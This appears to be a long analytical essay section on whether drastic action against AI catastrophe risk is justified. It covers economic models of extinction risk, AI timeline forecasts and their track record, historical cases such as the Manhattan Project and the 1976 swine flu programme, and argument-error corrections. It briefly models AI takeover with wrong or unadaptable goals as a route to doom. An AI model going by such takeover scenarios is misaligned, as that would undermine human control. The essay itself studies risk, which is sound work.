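Economists usually measure the benefit of AI as faster growth rather than longer life. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2024), as Bostrom summarises it, models a planner who must decide how long to use an AI that speeds up growth but has a constant yearly chance of causing extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

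A simplified version shows why. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year, with a 1% risk of extinction each year, and the planner wants to give people the best expected life after the AI is turned off. At first, a year of life is worth six times what a person consumes in it. Another year of AI is worthwhile because it gains 0.1 of a year's consumption, while the expected loss is 1% of 6, or 0.06. As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from buying more, so the ratio rises above six. The planner should stop when the ratio reaches ten, because the expected loss is then 1% of 10, or 0.1, which equals the gain.

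With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption is as valuable as the one before. The ratio then takes 40 years to reach ten, by which time people consume about 55 times as much as at the start and have run a total extinction risk of 33%. If each doubling is instead worth half as much as the one before, and the other assumptions stay the same, the planner should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of 4.4%.

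Jones also found that the planner should tolerate much more risk if AI makes people live longer. Extinction takes away years of life, so extra years keep their value relative to that loss, while extra purchases become worth less. This is much of why Bostrom's limits are so high.

A more recent calculation strongly favors caution. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept in return for rapid growth, and how much the planner would pay to eliminate that risk. They assume that growth stays near 1.75% a year while humans make the important decisions, but could approach 20–30% if AI took over.

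In their model, catastrophe can happen in two ways. An AI that takes over may have the wrong goals from the start, or it may begin with good goals and fail to correct them when circumstances change. If p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, p₂ that it takes over, p₃ that its goals are wrong, and p₄ that good goals cannot adapt, then

probability of doom = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

Setting all four chances to 0.5 gives about 19%. Growiec and Prettner know of no expert estimates of these chances, so they ask how much risk would be tolerable instead of trying to predict it.

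The answer again depends on how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Economists measure this with a number called curvature, which is 1 for logarithmic utility and higher when the value falls faster. The total value of consumption has an upper limit only if curvature is above 1. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1, which fit most estimates of how individuals behave.

This example applies their utility formula to a single gamble with invented numbers. Suppose people now consume ten times what they need to survive, and a successful AI would multiply that by 1,000. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth accepting for this gain, and the share of the new wealth that people should be willing to give up to remove a 10% risk.

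| Curvature | Highest acceptable risk of extinction | Share of new wealth worth giving up to remove a 10% risk |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 75% | 60% |
| 1.5 | 31% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 10% | 99.9% |

With a utility curvature of 2, people already have 90% of the maximum value that consumption could give them, so multiplying their wealth by another million would hardly raise the acceptable risk above 10%. Even with logarithmic utility, removing the risk is worth more than half of an enormous fortune.

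Growiec and Prettner's full model shows the same pattern. If the curvature of utility is above 1, the planner would pay a great deal to prevent extinction, and might prefer never to develop transformative AI if some risk could not be eliminated. Only unlimited utility can reverse that preference, and even then the planner would pay a remarkable amount for safety. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world invests far too little in safety research.

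That conclusion is more secure than the case for stopping altogether, since it holds whether or not utility has a limit. The case for stopping depends on the curvature of utility, which economists have estimated from ordinary choices about saving and risk. Growiec and Prettner warn that nobody knows whether those estimates also describe humanity's attitude to extinction. In their model, the only benefit of AI is higher consumption. If AI could also add centuries to people's lives, high curvature would be a much weaker reason to refuse it.

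### The worked case with these assumptions

The worked case left out the technology's possible benefits. Suppose now that the technology, if harmless, would bring existing people benefits worth 1,000. The drastic act, a complete halt, would forfeit all of them, and the measured step, a short delay, would forfeit a tenth. If the technology is harmless, the total loss is 1,100 for the drastic act and 110 for the measured step.

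Suppose that counting future lives, as the impersonal view does, raises the threatened loss from 1,000 to 10,000, and that later generations would still develop the technology after a halt. The table gives the expected losses at a credence of 0.8.

| | Original case | Benefits counted, existing people only | Benefits counted, future people included |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Carry on | 800 | 800 | 8,000 |
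| Measured step | 570 | 590 | 5,630 |
| Drastic act | 500 | 700 | 4,300 |
| Credence above which the drastic act beats the measured step | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.34 |

Once the benefits are counted, the calculation favors the measured step over the drastic act. Adding future people makes it favor the drastic act again, but only on the assumption that they would still receive the benefits after a halt. If the halt became permanent, as Bostrom fears it might, they would lose those benefits too, and the case for the drastic act would weaken.

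An expected-value calculation can therefore support either launching a dangerous machine or forbidding it. Someone who counts only existing people, expects them to die within decades anyway, and highly values extra centuries of life can justify launching it. Someone else who agrees on every probability can justify forbidding it if they count future generations or think people are already rich enough to gain little from further growth.

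## How have such forecasts, and the drastic acts based on them, turned out?

The published calculations mostly leave the probabilities open, but anyone who has to decide must estimate them. How far to trust those estimates depends partly on how accurate AI forecasts have been so far. Earlier cases in which governments acted, or nearly acted, on a frightening forecast also offer lessons.

### Where the AI forecasts stand

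The medians of 2047 and 2116 quoted earlier come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which covered 2,778 researchers. The organisers asked some of them when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could do the same for every occupation. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the second median should be no later than the first, but it was 69 years later.

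The wording probably explains most of this gap. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the people who got the second question had first estimated when four particular jobs, including surgeon, would be automated, and had tried to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a surgeon at work brings up difficulties that the words "every task" do not. The gap also appeared in the first survey of the series, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), whose respondents put full automation 122 years away. The analysis adds some uncertainty too. Respondents give only a few pairs of years and probabilities, so analysts have to choose a curve to fit to each answer and a way of combining the curves, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

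Forecasts have moved both later and earlier. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that when researchers surveyed in 2016 were asked again in 2019, their median forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076. Since then, forecasts have moved earlier. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the two medians fell by 13 and 48 years. Sarma and colleagues report that the median on the forecasting site Metaculus for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level ability across most kinds of work, went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

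Sarma and colleagues trust the direction of this shift more than any of the dates, because each method has a known weakness. Experts have no track record on this question, and in a small set of past predictions they tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they made the prediction. Forecasting sites need an event that a referee can check, which is usually easier to achieve than AGI itself. Models based on computing power depend on a guess about how much AGI will require. One influential model gave a median of about 2050 when it appeared in 2020, and gives about 2030 with newer data.

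By late 2026, forecasts ranged from the following year to the next century, partly because they described different events. The panel in the table below is the one behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Lee (2026) gives the panel's definition and median in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. The philosopher Toby Ord gave his date to the interviewer Robert Wiblin. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) explains his in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Two weeks later, the researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo gave theirs in a conversation Patel hosted, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). The last two rows are expectations, and the others are medians.

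| Who and when | Event | Date |
|---|---|---:|
| Surveyed researchers, 2023 | Machines could take over every occupation | 2116 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AI beats the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the human cost | 2050 |
| Surveyed researchers, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |
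| Ord, July 2026 | AI could take over the world if it wanted to, and science moves twice as fast | 2038 |
| Metaculus users, early 2026 | The site's own test for AGI | 2033 |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI matches the best human experts in every field | by 2030 |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | Superintelligence | 2027 |

Some forecasts don't specify an event. Lee notes that the investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027" and no definition. Unusually, Benaich grades his predictions every year (of last year's ten, two came true, five came partly true and three failed), but without a definition it is hard to see how he will grade this one.

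### What the disagreement is about

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. He changed his mind after watching AI solve hundreds of open problems in mathematics. He argues that current systems are very good at well-defined problems with checkable answers, and that AI research has more of these than mathematics does. Mathematicians want understanding, which a proof only partly provides, while AI researchers mostly want to know whether a new training recipe works. A system that can try thousands of recipes is therefore valuable even if it never produces a deep idea.

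Some of the best evidence comes from the testing organisation METR. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Sarma and colleagues report that this was nearly five hours for one leading model in December 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the length had been doubling every four months and that the November update found some abilities still improving exponentially. Models have more difficulty with work that requires judgment. METR's staff had models design new tests of AI and found none of the designs useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Patel's argument holds only if progress in AI research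 depends mostly on the kind of task METR timed, rather than on judgment.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also directly measures how much AI is speeding up AI research. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the gain probably came from AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the range of uncertainty at 1.3 to 3 times. A year of progress at the old pace would take about nine months at the bottom of that range and four months at the top. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can do little to narrow the range.

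Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will undergo an intelligence explosion and surpass every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Both thought the gap fairly small, since either figure is high enough to demand a serious plan. They are right about the need for a plan, but a gap of that size can decide which plan. In the worked case, 0.2 and 0.5 lie on opposite sides of the 0.45 above which the drastic act beats the measured step. (This assumes that an explosion would be sure to bring the threatened loss, which neither of them believes.)

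### How the short-range forecasts did

Some AI forecasts can already be checked. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in particular dangers, and others were superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting world events over short periods. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the questions were known, and the two groups had been about equally accurate overall, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

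Both the superforecasters and the experts underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models scored well above expectations on three standard tests, one of them in mathematics. In July 2025, AI also achieved a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this about a 2% chance of happening by 2025, and the experts about 9%.

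Forecasters kept making this mistake. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared his own forecasts and those of several groups with 18 months of actual progress. He had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% in September. Progress on famous open problems surprised people even more. In a December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a problem of the Millennium Prize class by about 2054. A year later, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. By Patel's account, AI solved one in the autumn of 2026, in 88 hours.

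The main exceptions were the forecasts of AI company heads, which Todd found slightly too optimistic, and *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which superintelligence arrives within three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that their own measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this to 75%. At that rate, a development expected after two years would take two years and eight months. So although the scenario looked wild in 2025, it was closer than the median expert's forecast.

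Forecasters have noticed this error too, and some current dates may already correct for it. Todd says that he had corrected for it by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo had moved his median for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. Moving these newer dates earlier again may correct the same mistake twice.

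The resolved questions are also an unusual selection. Most concern tests with checkable answers, because those are easy to forecast and score, and developers can also train models most easily on such tasks. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that nobody knows what task length on METR's measure would amount to full automation of coding, or whether any finite length would. Success on measurable tasks is good evidence that success on other tasks may come soon, but weaker evidence of when it will come.

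### Capability, transformation and catastrophe

People who say that powerful AI is near may be predicting that a system with a particular ability will exist, that it will change the economy and daily life on a large scale, or that it will do catastrophic harm. These three predictions have had very different records so far.

Most of the underestimates concern the first. Cautious forecasters have done well on the second. Todd and most others expected no large effect on national income or employment by now, and he finds none. Sarma and colleagues point out that American factories took two to four decades to turn electricity into higher productivity across the sector. They don't expect the same delay for software, which can reach everyone at once (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months). But they think a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect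 on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

Ord argues that the delay might persist even with superintelligence. He compares a brilliant new system to the brightest student of the year. Nobody would make that student head of Apple, because the job takes knowledge of the company, trusted relationships and years of seeing how decisions turn out. Running many copies of the system would help, but they could not learn from events that have not happened yet. He guesses that the delay would last between six months and twenty years, depending on the job.

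Forecasts of catastrophe have no track record, because extinction would leave nobody to score them and each year without it is consistent with both a low risk and a moderate one. In the tournament's long-run results, published with Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 3% among the experts and 0.4% among the superforecasters. The groups did not converge after months of argument, even with rewards for persuasion. Other people are far more worried than either group. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, a leading safety researcher, sees a 50% chance of disaster if developers proceed as fast as they can. The superforecasters' poor record of predicting AI test results is a reason to discount their low figure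 somewhat, but it does not show that Christiano's is right, because forecasting how fast AI will improve takes a different skill from forecasting what it will do.

One also can't infer a probability from people's policy preferences. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop work on the most advanced systems. A person could want that at a 5% risk or a 50% risk, depending on how much good and harm they think a slowdown would do.

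Separating the three predictions changes the arithmetic of the worked case. The credence in that case covers the whole forecast, including the loss, so it is the chance that the capability comes soon multiplied by the chance that it then brings the catastrophe. If someone puts the first chance at 0.8 and the second at 0.5, the product is 0.4 and the measured step is best. If the second is 0.03 instead, the product is 0.024 and carrying on is best. Even someone certain that the capability is coming soon should choose the drastic act only if the second chance is above 0.45.

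Faster progress therefore supports a drastic act less than it seems to. If laboratory progress raises the first chance from 0.5 to 0.9 while the second stays at 0.1, their product, the credence, rises only from 0.05 to 0.09, and the measured step is best at both values. The chance of transformation isn't a factor in this product, because the harm could come first. It matters a great deal to the argument for haste, because the gain there is a cure for ageing, which has to reach patients.

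Ord thinks people often misuse their uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive, either by picking whichever date suits them or by acting as if an early date were certain. He cannot rule out its arrival within nine months, and he wants governments to prepare for that. But he worries about companies that give up their principles to please whoever is in power now, and about safety advocates who do the same for whichever company is ahead. If the technology arrives in the late 2030s, those allies may no longer be in power or in the lead. He recommends that different people prepare for different dates. For instance, building a European alternative to American AI would be pointless if transformative AI is two years away, but might be the most important project of all if it is ten years away.

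Preparing also uses money that could go to other causes. In a podcast interview with Jacob Haimes, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that donors have moved large sums to AI safety from charities that can save a life for about $5,000. Haimes put spending on AI safety in 2024 at roughly $180 million. At $5,000 per life, that would save about 36,000 lives, although the charities might not have found that many people to save at that cost, and some of the donors might otherwise have given nothing.

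### Four earlier cases

Grants are not drastic acts, so examples of drastic action have to come from outside AI. The four cases below are famous, which is a poor basis for choosing a sample, because people remember disasters and embarrassments but tend to forget false alarms that did little harm. A danger that someone averted in time can also look like a false alarm afterwards. Even if the cases had been chosen at random, four would be too few to establish a rate. With one miss in four, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of misses would run from under 1% to about 80%. A single case can still refute a general rule, such as "it is always safer to act", and show which number in a calculation was wrong.

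Scientists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and some of the world's best physicists had stayed in Germany, so refugee scientists feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. Albert Einstein signed a warning to President Roosevelt in August 1939, and from 1942 the United States and its allies spent about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project to build one before Germany did.

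They also attacked the German effort directly, at a Norwegian plant that made heavy water for reactor experiments. Commandos wrecked its equipment in February 1943 without killing anyone. An American air raid that November killed about 20 civilians. In February 1944, saboteurs sank a ferry carrying the remaining heavy water to Germany, killing 18 people, most of them Norwegian civilians.

By early 1942 the German army had decided that an atomic bomb would come too late to affect the war, and only modest reactor research continued. In November 1944 an Allied intelligence team found a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg, which showed that Germany had no bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had joined the Manhattan Project because of the German threat, left at the end of that year. Almost everyone else stayed, and by August 1945 the target was Japan. Estimates of the deaths in Hiroshima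 and Nagasaki by the end of 1945 range from about 110,000 to more than 200,000.

The original decision is easy to defend. In 1942 a German bomb was a real possibility, and the Allies could have lost the war if they had no answer to it. The later attacks in Norway are harder to defend, since they killed people to delay a weapon that nobody was building, though the Allies could not have known that. The clearest error came after Strasbourg, when the project continued even though the forecast that had justified it was known to be false. It continued because it had acquired a second purpose in the war with Japan. Whether that purpose justified the bombings is disputed, but the fear of Hitler has no bearing on the question.

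**Preventive war.** After 1945 only the United States had atomic bombs, but the Soviet Union was expected to build them too. Some people concluded that a nuclear war would follow and that it was better to fight while only one side had the bomb. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to threaten war unless Moscow accepted international control of atomic energy. In a 1948 letter he wrote that such a war would be worthwhile even though it would devastate western Europe. The mathematician John von Neumann reportedly favoured attacking at once. In a speech in August 1950, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews proposed starting a war to compel peace, and the White House disowned the speech. A few days later the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to.

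They were right that the Soviet Union would get the bomb, and if anything they expected it too late. American intelligence had named mid-1953 as the most probable date, but the first test took place in August 1949. The catastrophe they forecast has not happened in the 77 years since, but one lucky outcome doesn't prove that the risk was small, and the world came close to nuclear war at least once, over Cuba in 1962.

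The best argument against preventive war at the time was that it might not work. A military committee under General Hubert Harmon reported in May 1949 that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but the committee thought it would not make the Soviet Union surrender. Government planners rejected preventive war in 1950 partly because Soviet troops could still have overrun much of Europe. So C was in the millions of lives and e was doubtful, which made the proposal bad even for someone who thought a later war quite likely. Advocates could reply that the later war might kill hundreds of millions, but this would justify an attack only if the attack would have prevented that war, and a Soviet Union that survived would have had a strong reason to build the bomb faster.

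In early 1976 a new swine flu virus infected about 230 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one. It resembled the virus thought to have caused the 1918 pandemic. Experts said a new pandemic was possible, but the health secretary told the budget office in a memo that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans that year. President Ford announced in March that the government would vaccinate the whole country.

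The virus never spread beyond the base. About 45 million people had the vaccine between October and December, when officials stopped the programme because some recipients were developing Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is usually temporary but sometimes fatal. Later studies estimated about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or some 450 cases. The official review, by Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, criticised the overconfidence of the specialists, whom nobody had required to state a probability, and the failure to separate the decision to make the vaccine from the decision to use it.

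This was a false alarm, but it may have been worth acting on. If all 218 million Americans had taken the vaccine, about 2,200 would have developed the syndrome, and at a death rate of one in twenty, about 110 would have died. If a pandemic would have killed a million people and the vaccine could have prevented half of those deaths, the threshold credence, counting deaths alone, was 110/500,000, or about 0.02%. If a pandemic would have killed only 10,000, the threshold was about 2%. Officials didn't know about the side effect, but few of them would have put the chance of a pandemic below 0.02%. The stronger criticism is that stockpiling the vaccine, the measured step in this case, would have kept most of the protection and harmed nobody unless the virus returned. Supporters of stockpiling had to assume that doctors could vaccinate people faster than the flu could spread, which was uncertain.

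**Britain in March 2020.** In the last case, the government acted too late. By the end of January 2020 it had good evidence that a dangerous new coronavirus was spreading between people. In early March its advisers thought Britain was several weeks behind Italy, and some officials worried that the public would tire of restrictions imposed too soon. The government advised people to avoid unnecessary contact on 16 March and ordered them to stay at home on 23 March. By then infections had been doubling about every three days, which meant they grew about fivefold each week.

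In November 2025 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, found that the response had been "too little, too late". It called February 2020 a lost month and saw no scientific basis for the worry that people would tire of restrictions. Citing modelling, it concluded that a compulsory lockdown a week earlier would have cut deaths in England in the first wave, up to July, by 48%, or about 23,000. That figure is less certain than its precision suggests. People were already keeping apart before the order, so a model can easily overstate the lockdown's effect, and some of the people saved in the spring might have caught the virus in the winter, before they could be vaccinated. If the true figure were half as large, an earlier lockdown would still have prevented more than 11,000 deaths.

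The lockdown was itself a drastic act. It closed schools, delayed treatment for other illnesses and suspended ordinary liberties. The Inquiry did not treat it as a measure to use early. It thought that milder measures, taken when there were fewer cases, might have made the lockdown shorter or even unnecessary. On that view, the government's mistake was not taking those measures in February, which left it needing a lockdown in March.

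## What if the reasoning behind the forecast is mistaken?

The governments in all four cases relied on somebody's reasoning about German physics, Soviet intentions or the spread of a virus. Such reasoning can contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. This possibility is called argument error, and a probability calculated from the reasoning usually doesn't allow for it.

Suppose experts calculate that the probability of a catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the probability if the experts' argument is sound. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. Then

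P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A),

where P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true. The experts have calculated only P(X|A). If there is one chance in a thousand that their argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is, the last term alone comes to one in a million. The overall probability is then about a thousand times the experts' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that they made a mistake.

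Assuming an error rate of one in a thousand is optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Even with lives at stake, hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time.

An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The designers of a 1954 hydrogen bomb test understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the explosion was about twice as large as the highest prediction. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program gave its results in imperial units and another treated them as metric.

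### The Large Hadron Collider

*Probing the Improbable* uses the Large Hadron Collider, which smashes protons together at very high energies, as its test case. Before it started up, some people feared it would make a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The physicists Giddings and Mangano gave three arguments against this, each meant to hold if the previous one failed. Black holes that small should evaporate immediately. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and the Earth would long ago have trapped charged ones made by cosmic rays. If they were both stable and uncharged, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

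According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano said in a talk at Oxford that the probability of disaster was below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance that some part of the reasoning is wrong must be far larger.

Physicists had already made such a mistake. A safety analysis for an earlier collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, put the risk at less than two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the analysis, so even a one in 10,000 chance of an error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw after the collider had been running for five years. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but people would observe a surviving Earth even if most planets like it had been destroyed.

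For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people then alive, the probability of a disaster that killed everyone had to be below about 1.5 in ten million. If the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low and wanted further analysis.

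The chance of disaster if the argument is flawed is the weakest part of their case, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. When Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the Brookhaven argument, they got a limit of one in a trillion per year, 2,000 times lower than the original. The collider at Geneva has since run for years without harm, but this is weak evidence about who was right, because even if the risk were one in ten million, the collider would almost certainly have done no harm.

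Critics worried that this reasoning would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that, without a plausible mechanism for disaster, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to be fatal, so the two risks cancel. They also apply the method to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the one-in-a-billion estimate should stand, the 10% chance that they are right raises the overall estimate to about one in ten million.

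### High estimates come down

The same correction also lowers very high estimates, as Ord and colleagues note. They expected it to matter little for moderate probabilities such as 10%, because they had in mind arguments that are almost certainly sound, but few arguments about an unprecedented technology are that reliable.

In the worked case, suppose an argument for the forecast gives a probability of 0.9 if it is sound. The forecaster has a credence of 0.4 in its soundness, and would give the forecast a probability of 0.05 if it is unsound. The overall credence is

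0.9 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.39.

At a credence of 0.9, the expected loss is 550 for the drastic act and 640 for the measured step. At 0.39, it is 295 for the drastic act and 283 for the measured step. The measured step now has the lower expected loss because the credence has fallen below 0.45, the point at which the two losses are equal.

This result is sensitive to both new numbers. The drastic act would still be best if the forecaster's credence in the argument were above about 0.47, or if the fallback probability, which applies if the argument is unsound, were above 0.15 instead of 0.05. A forecaster therefore needs to say what they would believe without their main argument.

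Sceptics have to make the same correction. Suppose someone has an argument that, if sound, gives the forecast a probability of 0.001. Their credence that the argument is sound is 0.8, and if it isn't, they would give the forecast a probability of 0.2. Their overall credence in the forecast is then about 0.041, which is above 0.033, so they should take the measured step instead of carrying on as before. Doubts about arguments tend to move extreme credences towards the middle, and in the worked case the measured step is the best choice for most middling credences.

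The estimate of an act's effectiveness also comes from an argument. Suppose the reasoning about each act has a 0.7 chance of being sound, and the act achieves nothing if it isn't. Expected effectiveness then falls from 0.5 to 0.35 for the drastic act and from 0.3 to 0.21 for the measured step, while their costs stay the same. The drastic act now beats the measured step only if credence in the forecast is above 90/(0.14 × 1,000), or about 0.64.

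Someone whose probability already allows for errors in the argument shouldn't lower it again for the same reason. *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, an essay from the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues instead that people should hesitate more over a 50% probability when the reasoning behind it is shakier. This is wrong if they have to make a final choice today, because the expected losses are the same either way, but right if they can wait, because new evidence is more likely to change a shaky 50%.

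### Does a 1% chance have to be earned?

Estimates of the stakes can also be wrong, and two philosophers disagree about what this implies. In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, Chappell (2025) argues that someone who is 99% sure of a model in which little is at stake can't conclude that the expected stakes are low, because the other 1% may belong to a model in which they are enormous. He thinks it is a mistake to calculate as if the most probable model were certain.

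His main example is the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that the risk of human extinction is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the next few centuries. Suppose the risk this century is 20%. If it stays at 20% in every later century, eliminating this century's risk adds only one century to humanity's expected future, because another disaster will probably come soon. If the risk drops to one in 500,000 per century after this one, eliminating this century's risk adds about 100,000 centuries. Someone who gives the hypothesis only a 1% chance should still expect a gain of about 1,000 centuries, and nearly all of that gain comes from a hypothesis they think is false.

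David Thorstad wrote that the time of perils hypothesis is probably false and that the arguments for it are inconclusive. Chappell replies that neither point is enough to show that the expected stakes are low, because that requires showing that the hypothesis has a negligible probability.

Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, calls this reply the nontrivial probability gambit. He accepts multiplying probabilities by stakes but objects to giving a strong claim a probability like 1% without evidence. Anyone can invent claims with enormous stakes, such as that everyone in the future will be tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols. He would put the probability of that claim below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. There are countless such claims about the far future, and many exclude one another, so most must be extremely improbable.

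The time of perils hypothesis also combines several claims. In the versions behind the largest estimates, existential risk is 10–20% this century, falls by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000 within a few centuries, and then stays low for a million years or more. Thorstad doesn't think it obvious that this combination deserves a probability of 1%, or even 10⁻¹⁵. He adds that each use of the gambit leaves less expected value for the next. If an argument needs three independent claims with a 1% chance each, the chance that all are true is one in a million, and an expected gain of 100,000 centuries shrinks to a tenth of a century.

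The table shows why the exact probability matters. In it, the loss of 1,000 in the worked case is equivalent to one century of humanity's future.

| Credence in the time of perils | Expected centuries gained | Drastic act beats the measured step above |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 1,001 | 0.0005 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 0.23 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1.01 | 0.45 |

Someone with a credence of 0.39 in the forecast should choose the drastic act if the time of perils hypothesis has a probability of one in 100,000, but the measured step if its probability is one in ten million. It is hard to imagine evidence that would let us reliably distinguish those two probabilities.

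In a comment on Thorstad's post, Chappell said that Thorstad had misread him. He had used 1% as an illustration for readers who found it reasonable, and he objected that Thorstad's paper treated "inconclusive" as if it settled the question. He had also allowed for opposite possibilities that cancel out, but he thinks the carols are far less credible than the time of perils. Another commenter suggested that they differ because people want to avoid extinction and will keep working to prevent it, whereas hardly anyone will ever want the carols.

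One of Chappell's readers objected that expecting a very long future requires absurd confidence about every distant century, but then withdrew the objection. If the chance of extinction in the Nth century is about 1/N, the chance of lasting at least N centuries also falls roughly as 1/N. The expected length of the future is the sum of those chances, and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. This reasoning partly answers Thorstad's point about combined claims, but it shows only that a long future is credible. Someone defending an act also has to show that the act would make that future more likely.

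Chappell and Thorstad agree that a claim can matter even if it is probably false, but not if it is sufficiently improbable. They disagree about what probability to start from. Thorstad thinks a strong claim should have a tiny probability until somebody provides evidence for it. Chappell thinks nobody can treat their own starting point as the default, and that confidently giving a claim a negligible probability is itself a strong position. Refusing to give a probability doesn't avoid the problem. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that doing nothing is also a choice, and that people often have to choose using rough and disputed probabilities.

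Chappell is right about the arithmetic, but his principle is a better reason to study a danger than to take drastic action against it, because it applies equally to the harm the action might do. Suppose the drastic act is an air strike with a 1% chance of starting a war that would cause a loss of 10,000. That chance adds 100 to the act's expected loss and raises the credence needed for it to beat the measured step from 0.45 to 0.95. Thorstad's demand for evidence applies to that 1% too, but past wars provide some evidence, whereas nobody has experience of the distant future.

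### The optimizer's curse

Even if every estimate is right on average, the highest one is probably too high. Suppose planners compare three drastic actions: an air strike, a cyberattack and a seizure of computer chips. Each would prevent 30% of the loss, but each estimate is independently equally likely to be 10% or 50%. The planners choose the action with the highest estimate, which is 50% unless all three estimates are 10%, a one-in-eight chance. The chosen action's estimate therefore averages 45%, although the action would prevent only 30% of the loss.

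In the worked case, this error would make the drastic act the worse choice at any credence. With an effectiveness of 0.3 and a cost of 100, the act would prevent no more than the measured step and cost ten times as much.

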